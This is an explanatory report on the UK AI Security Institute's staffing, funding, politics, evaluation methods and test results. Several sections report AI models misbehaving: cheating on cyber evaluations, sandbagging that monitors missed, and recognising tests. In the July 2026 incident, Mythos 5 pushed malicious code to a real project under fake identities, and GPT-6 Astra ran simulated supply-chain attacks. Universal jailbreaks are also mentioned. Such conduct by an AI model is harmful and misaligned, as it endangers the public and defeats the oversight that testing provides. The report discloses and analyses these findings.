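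This delay matters because access to government secrets was one reason for having a public institute. Wallich says slow, restrictive vetting can shut recent arrivals out of classified discussions, however much they know about the technology. For example, the person who best understands how a model helped with a simulated attack may be unable to attend a classified meeting about real attackers.

The institute says that requirements vary by role and that some roles need no vetting. It has also recruited from the intelligence agencies, so cleared colleagues can presumably carry questions and results between the two groups. This works well enough for simple questions but is less suited to a long technical argument in which each side needs to know what the other knows.

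### Staff numbers and money

The institute reported having more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described the team as growing at the end of that year but gave no numbers.

The institute's total headcount is uncertain. The Star reports roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low, since the institute counts more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. A reported total of about 250 is plausible, but neither the Star nor the institute confirms it.

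The institute's funding was £66 million per financial year in mid-2026, about 26 times the £2.5 million that the CDEI had for a year in 2019. The institute said it also had long-term resourcing commitments. The Star reports that £360 million of government money backs the institute, which would last about five and a half years at the 2026 rate.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year to the existing £66 million, an increase of 45%. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, its budget would almost triple, and it might struggle to hire quickly enough to use it.

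On top of its budget, the institute has priority access to public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource and a programme for exascale supercomputers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. These resources are worth more than £1.5 billion, but the institute shares them with other users, so that figure does not measure its own spending on computers.

### Help from outside

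Some of the best researchers will never take a government job, but the institute can still fund their work. By mid-2026 it had more than £15 million available for grants. In its first year it funded research on AI's wider risks to society. It also offered bounties for new evaluations and for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Beaumont reported that the institute's funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals in 2025.

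Grants buy ideas and results from a wider group than the institute could employ. They can't replace permanent testers, because an outside academic usually has no security clearance or access to unreleased models, and can't drop other work when a developer offers access for a week.

Outsiders can also use the institute's free software. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, its testing platform, which some leading developers were already using. Staff later added tools for running cyber tests, isolating models during testing, and studying how to control a model that might not follow instructions.

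Sharing Inspect also serves the institute's own interests. Outside users can find faults in the software, and researchers who have used it at a university or company need less training when they join the institute. Sharing it also lets other people check how the institute runs its tests, even when the results are secret. But developers can practise on published evaluations, so the institute needs private ones as well.

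By its first anniversary, in November 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 16 models, though its staff wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. They had built automated question sets, brought in experts to probe models by hand, and run experiments comparing people who had AI help with people who did not.

The institute has also trained other officials. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. The course may help them ask better questions about test results, though it cannot train them to do the testing themselves.

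### Turnover and ties to the companies

Some staff call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Short stays are useful in such a fast-changing field because somebody who left a frontier developer last month knows more about current methods than somebody who left five years ago. But each time someone leaves, the institute loses knowledge of why a test was designed a particular way or how a developer behaved the last time its model failed.

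Neither the careers page nor Beaumont's review gives a turnover rate for ordinary staff, but turnover among the institute's leaders was high in 2026. Beaumont had joined a few months before the end of 2025 and was still interim director in mid-2026. By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It lost its chief technology officer and chief scientist between June and November, and Yarin Gal had also left his post as research director. The careers page still carried endorsements from Irving and Gal.

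The institute responds to turnover mostly by continuing to recruit. It also offers good parental leave, hybrid working and money for training, which might persuade some staff to stay longer.

People who move between the institute and industry pose a different problem. A former OpenAI manager knows where a company is likely to have cut corners, but may also be too ready to accept a former colleague's explanation. Hogarth dealt with his conflict of interest by selling his shares, but a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a conflict that can't be removed that way.

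It is unclear how often testers go back to the companies. Wallich went to a non-profit, and Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Neither move was to a developer whose models they had judged, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

The institute also works with developers as a research partner. In late 2025 it agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. The UK government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere that commit the companies to work with the institute. The institute may need these arrangements to get good access while it lacks legal powers, but they also give its staff reasons to stay on friendly terms with the firms they test.

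The institute says working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the leading models. Both could be true if developers discuss their safety methods but keep their training data and techniques secret. In that case, the testers can see what a model does but may be unable to find out why.

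The government's wider plans involve similar dependence. The Treasury's October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, with up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers will therefore accept valuable help from both companies while another part of the government tests their products.

### From DSIT to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and within weeks broke up DSIT, the institute's home department. Civil Service World reported the change on 21 July in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The next day, ministers faced an urgent question in the House of Lords pressing them to explain their strategy and funding for AI and science, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

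Burnham split DSIT's work among several departments. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute would go to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The transparency standard that began at the CDEI therefore ended up in a different department from the institute.

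Burnham also set up a new AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy from the centre. Despite its name, its job differs from that of Sunak's 2023 taskforce, because it is meant to find opportunities for growth and better public services as well as set policy. The Cabinet Office now has to both promote AI in government and house the people who look for its dangers, which is much the same combination of tasks that DSIT had.

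On 30 November, the institute's website still placed it within DSIT. But the Cabinet Office has published some of the government's recent announcements about the institute, including one in October that it issued jointly with the institute, so the transfer seems to have gone ahead.

Burnham could move the institute like this because no act of Parliament fixed its place in government. In November 2024 the institute said the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which it called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Ministers had made a similar promise to the CDEI in 2018 and dropped that promise three years later.

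So far the institute has gained from the reorganisation. It moved closer to the Prime Minister, received a promise of more money, and took on new duties. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to serious AI-agent incidents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A later Prime Minister could reverse these changes as easily as Burnham made them.

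### Jade Leung's change of job

For a time, much of the institute's connection with Downing Street ran through Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then under Burnham. On 23 September 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would step back from both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons.

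She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside her part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

Leung's dual role was efficient because she knew what the tests had found when she briefed the Prime Minister. It also left the institute vulnerable if her circumstances changed. Her new posts keep her experience available, but the next adviser may come from outside the institute and have other priorities.

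### The letter to the Prime Minister

Two months later the institute's directors warned Burnham themselves in a letter dated 29 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and the government published the letter that afternoon at his request.

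The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) says that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

The directors gave their main conclusion in the second passage. They "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They thought this could have significant consequences for harm. In a third passage, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They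 saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham went a little further than the passages he read, telling MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment after the first quotation. The difference matters because the directors had stressed their uncertainty on that point.

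The letter is a broad judgement about where AI is heading, which no single evaluation could establish. Tests can show that models are improving and that safeguards fail under attack. To conclude that control may fall behind, the directors also had to forecast both companies' research and safety methods that nobody has invented yet. The published passages give no probability that ministers could compare with, say, the risk of a pandemic.

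Still, the directors' advice reached the Prime Minister on a Sunday and Parliament the next day. Burnham announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) added that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

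The letter was only one cause of these decisions. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency. The day before the date on the letter, he had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis. He told MPs that people in the companies were also worried and wanted governments to intervene. Sunak had heard a similar warning from the same two men in 2023, when he had no institute to ask for a second opinion.

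## What have the UK institute's tests found, and how reliable are they?

The institute had been testing models for three years when its directors wrote to Burnham. Most of its published results concern hacking, biology and chemistry, models' unsupervised work, and safeguards against misuse. Models have improved quickly in all these areas. The tests have serious weaknesses, many of which the institute's own staff found.

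### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. Staff then choose which models to test. The AI Security Institute explained in 2024 that in its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing systems.

Next, staff turn the threat into tasks that a computer can mark. In a capture-the-flag task, they hide a short piece of text, the "flag", in a computer system, and the model must exploit a weakness in the system to reach it. To test longer attacks, they build a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete many steps in order.

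A model's test score means little without a human comparison. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), staff sorted cyber tasks into four levels, from those a technical non-expert could do to those that usually take more than ten years' experience. Experts also estimated how long a skilled person would need for each task. So when the institute writes that a model can do an hour-long cyber task, the hour may be an estimate rather than the measured time of a person doing it. The biology tests have a firmer baseline, because people with PhDs or similar experience answered the same questions as the models.

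The model also needs tools, such as a command line, and a limit on how much computing it can use. Both affect the score. In one experiment, staff spent two weeks improving the software that connected a leading model to its tools. They did not change the model itself, but the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) usually run each task ten times. A capture-the-flag task is easy to mark because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, but the score can still mislead. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a staff review of 6,390 transcripts, the step-by-step records of test runs, which found refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. High scores can also be wrong. In July 2026, AISI reported that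 it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

The institute reports its results to the developer and to officials. It publishes some of them but keeps the details of its most dangerous test tasks secret to prevent misuse. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't check part of the work.

### The Trends Report of December 2025

The *Trends Report* was the institute's first public analysis of how its results had changed over time. It drew on two years of research and more than 30 frontier systems. These are some of its main figures:

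| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | 42% in mid-2025 |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Biology questions | 40% below PhD holders in 2022 | Up to 60% above them in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

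The figures track the best model at each date, so they are a poor guide to how a typical model performs. The institute also warned that the figures were not a forecast and that its tests probably underestimated what models could do.

The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. But models were still poor at long attacks. In one cyber range with nine flags, they were getting better at finding the easiest of the first three flags but seldom found the other two.

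The biology result is less alarming than it sounds. The PhD holders scored only 38% on the institute's difficult open-ended questions, so a model that did 60% better still scored only about 61%.

A more useful test measured how much models helped people. The institute asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 out of 100 people succeeded with only the internet, which is odds of one to four, then about 54 out of 100 would succeed with the model (confidence interval 41 to 66).

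Carrying out laboratory instructions is harder than writing them, but the institute also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because they were more determined. These studies came closest of all the institute's tests to measuring marginal risk, but the institute had yet to publish most of this work.

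In every system they tried, testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. Some developers had made such attacks much harder to find, particularly for biological misuse, but basic methods that anyone could look up worked on other recent systems.

The institute also looked for signs that a model might escape human control. Models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test, when testers asked them to, but the institute had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said more broadly that no model in the tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", a statement that was out of date within eight months.

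### What the 2026 tests added

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level cyber tasks 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model could do any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that might take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

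Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress because it includes the failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

In December GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy simulation in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It is therefore hard to know how many runs would have succeeded on the network the testers meant to build. Whatever the exact success rate, an attacker who can spend $50 on an attempt can afford many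 failures.

The institute also compared closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint assessment with the US centre, a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

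Ministers can use the gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. If testers find a new hacking ability in a closed model in July, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability between November and February. After that, no developer can withdraw it, and users can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of an open model's training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for models that design proteins, but that further training might undo it. In February it had also announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended closed models. The seven hours of expert effort in the *Trends Report* may therefore overstate the work a well-equipped attacker would need.

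### How a small computing budget hides ability

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. That July, the institute's *More compute, more capability* showed how much larger budgets affected test results.

The institute measured the longest cyber task, in human working time, that a leading model had an 80% chance of completing. The same model managed tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who saw only the first figure would have underestimated the length of task the model could complete by a factor of seven. The institute had estimated from small budgets that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would take about 13 months to improve sevenfold.

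A tight token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. According to the institute, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A model limited to 2.5 million tokens can often finish the short tasks but runs out partway through the long ones, and the tester records a failure. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so anyone who had tested it with 2.5 million would have concluded that no available model could carry out the attack.

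Small token budgets also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about three months. The *Trends Report*'s eight-month doubling time was based on a somewhat different measure, but it now looks far too long.

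More computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. But on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

### What a clean record can prove

Testing for dangerous behaviour is harder than testing for ability. Solving a difficult task once shows that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well 300 times may still behave badly on the next run.

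Suppose testers run a model 300 times and never see it attack anyone without permission. If it really did so in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no attacks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. A company that ran the model on a million similar tasks could still see almost 10,000 attacks.

This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. Testers would need 3,000 clean runs to get it below 0.1%, and three million to get it below one in a million. The institute often runs each task ten times. If all ten runs are clean, the exact limit is about 26%. Ten runs are therefore adequate for measuring a common ability but nearly useless for ruling out a rare disaster.

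The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that one run does not affect another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Researchers can find problems more easily in a limited number of runs by choosing situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, but it is then harder to estimate how often customers would encounter them.

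### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking network, and act differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term does not imply that the model is conscious.

The institute's own systems have contained such clues. In April 2026 the institute tested an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated area for testing software. Staff had tried to hide where the agent was, but it still identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

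Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Its investigators examined activity inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a significant choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were 32% to 36%. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

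Without that estimate, nobody can correct the results properly. If a model behaves harmfully in 2% of tests, recognises 43% of the tests as tests, and always behaves well in those, then all the harm comes from the other 57%. Its rate of harmful behaviour in situations it takes to be real is therefore about 3.5%. That correction would be manageable, but if the model recognised every test of one danger, the testers would see no harm of that kind and have nothing to correct.

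Sandbagging has also been observed in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that its monitors mostly missed this, according to Kovacs (2026), *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

In July 2026 the institute saw a model attack real people after concluding that they were part of the exercise. People usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave better than normal when it suspects a test.

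### The July 2026 incident

The AI Security Institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Staff began reviewing the test within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, describes what they found.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent went beyond its task and took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in all. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

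Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine runs without such an action are consistent with a true rate as high as 28%, so the test did not show that those models were safe. The nine Mythos 5 runs that included such actions were also not fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

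Testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not broken out of their sandbox. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

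The AI Security Institute had some warning, because it published its finding about cheating in cyber tests on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. Staff therefore knew that models looked for forbidden shortcuts, but they had not yet limited what models could reach online while doing so. The incident report concedes that the institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

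OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported similar incidents, so Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, remarked that "it happened again". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second outside tester disclosed cases on the same day as the institute. According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' models were. That is hard to believe of the institute's report, which describes its own mistakes.

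### Why the model did it

In October the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test as a simulation and studied how the model reasoned. It often decided that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less prominently.

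iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in the original incident reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosted the software project. The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test scenario.

These findings make it harder to excuse bad behaviour in a simulation by saying the model knew nobody would get hurt, because Mythos 5 made the same assumption about real people and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such behaviour is still weaker evidence than an attack by a model that believes its victims are real.

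Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more likely to detect that they were in a test. Counting attacks cannot settle this, because both explanations predict fewer of them. Settling it would require a test realistic enough that the newer models did not detect it.

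The institute also used simulation to check GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Other AI models simulated the computer systems and people, so nothing the model did could affect the real world. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, even though its instructions were only to complete a cyber evaluation. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). As in July, the testers had turned off the filters designed to block such attacks.

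### Evidence of competence and of failure

The institute stopped the July activity three days after it began. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a comparable incident from January 2026 that the company identified only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The institute also told the people and organisations affected, published its own errors, and planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator. An organisation without technical staff could hardly have reconstructed 19 actions from the records of 122 runs.

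But the institute, a government body, ran software for three days without knowing that the software was trying to deceive members of the public. General security monitoring raised the alert, because the institute had no system designed to monitor cyber tests as they ran. Its experts understood AI models well enough to find a new danger but had not built a safe enough test environment, which is easier to fix than a lack of expertise.

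The repairs took about two months, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and changed how staff design tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing by 1 October. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the future, requiring a test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

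Safer tests may be less informative. A model with no internet access may do worse than a real attacker would, and a model in a complete simulation may be more likely to notice that its environment is simulated. The institute hopes that precise network controls will let it keep its tests mostly realistic.

### Did anyone act on the results?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. It also works with companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards, and the increase from ten minutes to seven hours shows that at least one developer's safeguards became much stronger than another's had been. The companies were also adding their own training and monitoring, so the institute can't claim all the credit. The number of vulnerabilities would be more informative if developers published which ones they had fixed before release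 and which they had decided to leave unfixed.

The July incident had clearer effects. It led Anthropic to investigate its own model and the institute to change how it tests. GitHub worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left behind.

It is harder to tell whether a test affected a decision about releasing a model. The institute's findings on Mythos Preview came out after Anthropic had announced the model, so they could have influenced the announcement only if the company had already seen them in private. OpenAI had access to outside testing of GPT-6 Astra before release, but a published attack rate does not show whether the company delayed anything or strengthened a safeguard because of the testing. A private warning might leave no public trace, whether the company acted on it or ignored it.

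The clearest government response is Burnham's decision to read the directors' letter to MPs, though he had other reasons to act. In September he had already committed the UK to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The AI Security Institute took a leading role in that work, and argued in October that risks were now appearing earlier, while models were still being developed. Its July incident supports the argument, since Mythos 5 was running with its filters off in a form the public could not buy. The government's October work on responding to AI-agent incidents may also be partly a response to the July incident, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own.

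## What happens when a developer withholds a model?

The UK institute can test a closed model only if the developer agrees. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and ministers had no legal means of getting it. European Union officials, by contrast, have been able since August 2026 to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

### How voluntary access works

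Before releasing a model, a developer lets the testers use it remotely while keeping the model on its own computers. The developer sees the results, then decides whether to change anything and when to launch. For the most dangerous tests, the institute also wants a version with the safety filters switched off.

The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere are memoranda of understanding, statements of intent that neither side can enforce in court. They do not require a company to submit every new model, allow a minimum time for testing or wait for the results. Anthropic could therefore withhold Mythos 5.1 without breaking a contract.

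Outsiders also struggle to learn when a company has refused the institute access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for its Gemini 3 model. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary questions. Ministers are more open when the answer is favourable. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

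The companies were slow to cooperate at first. Several leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should help test their next models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute any early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Anthropic submitted a model two months later, and OpenAI had done so by the end of the year. The delay may have come as much from working out the practical details as from reluctance.

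American politicians have worried about the same weakness. In May 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a letter asking what the US government could do if a company refused to share a model "for financial or political reasons". The UK institute soon faced another problem, because a developer's government may object to sharing a model even when the developer is willing.

### Washington's control over American models

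On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) reports that the order applied at once, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days before access began to return.

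The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 again by late July, when the model attacked real people, so any interruption to its work was short. But the order showed that a US official could cut off a British tester's access before any UK minister could respond.

Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI safety institute, told the regulatory news service MLex that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. A South Korean official said that the US government's influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national institutes.

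An American executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework that gives federal agencies priority access to frontier models. The government kept the framework secret, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask President Trump to publish it. Without the text, the UK institute found it hard to plan because it could not know how long American reviewers might keep a model or what would satisfy them.

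### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved users. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the model had relaxed safeguards, and American organisations similar to the UK body were able to test it. The Financial Times first reported the story, and other outlets followed on 9 September.

The company announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. The announcement did not explain who wanted the restriction. Jones reports that the company had developed one of the two access schemes, the one for life scientists, in partnership with the US government.

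In the Commons that day, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also provide solutions. The Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Neither Burnham nor the Cabinet Office said in reply what the government would do about Mythos 5.1.

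*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. Those fears looked well founded two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

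A senior American official gave two reasons for the delay: the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, and it felt entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation that holds it adds to the risk of a leak, and the US government would like to repair its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the delay postpones their repairs.

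The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the institute's work on GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless the American reviewers had already finished their review.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times. The next day Narayan, now attending Cabinet as AI minister, confirmed that British testing before release would continue. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change. He gave some of the credit to an AI summit that King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives.

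Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But Stan reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that he also said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House had withdrawn a request but could make another.

Commentators usually mention the 17-day gap between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days.

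### Which models the institute got to test

| Model | Testing by the UK institute |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and Fable, released by June 2026 | Access before release, according to a minister |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, released 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released 22 September | Unconfirmed |
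| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested by 1 December, with cyber safeguards disabled |

The three models came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated them as the ones the White House meant, but neither company had replied to a request for confirmation by publication.

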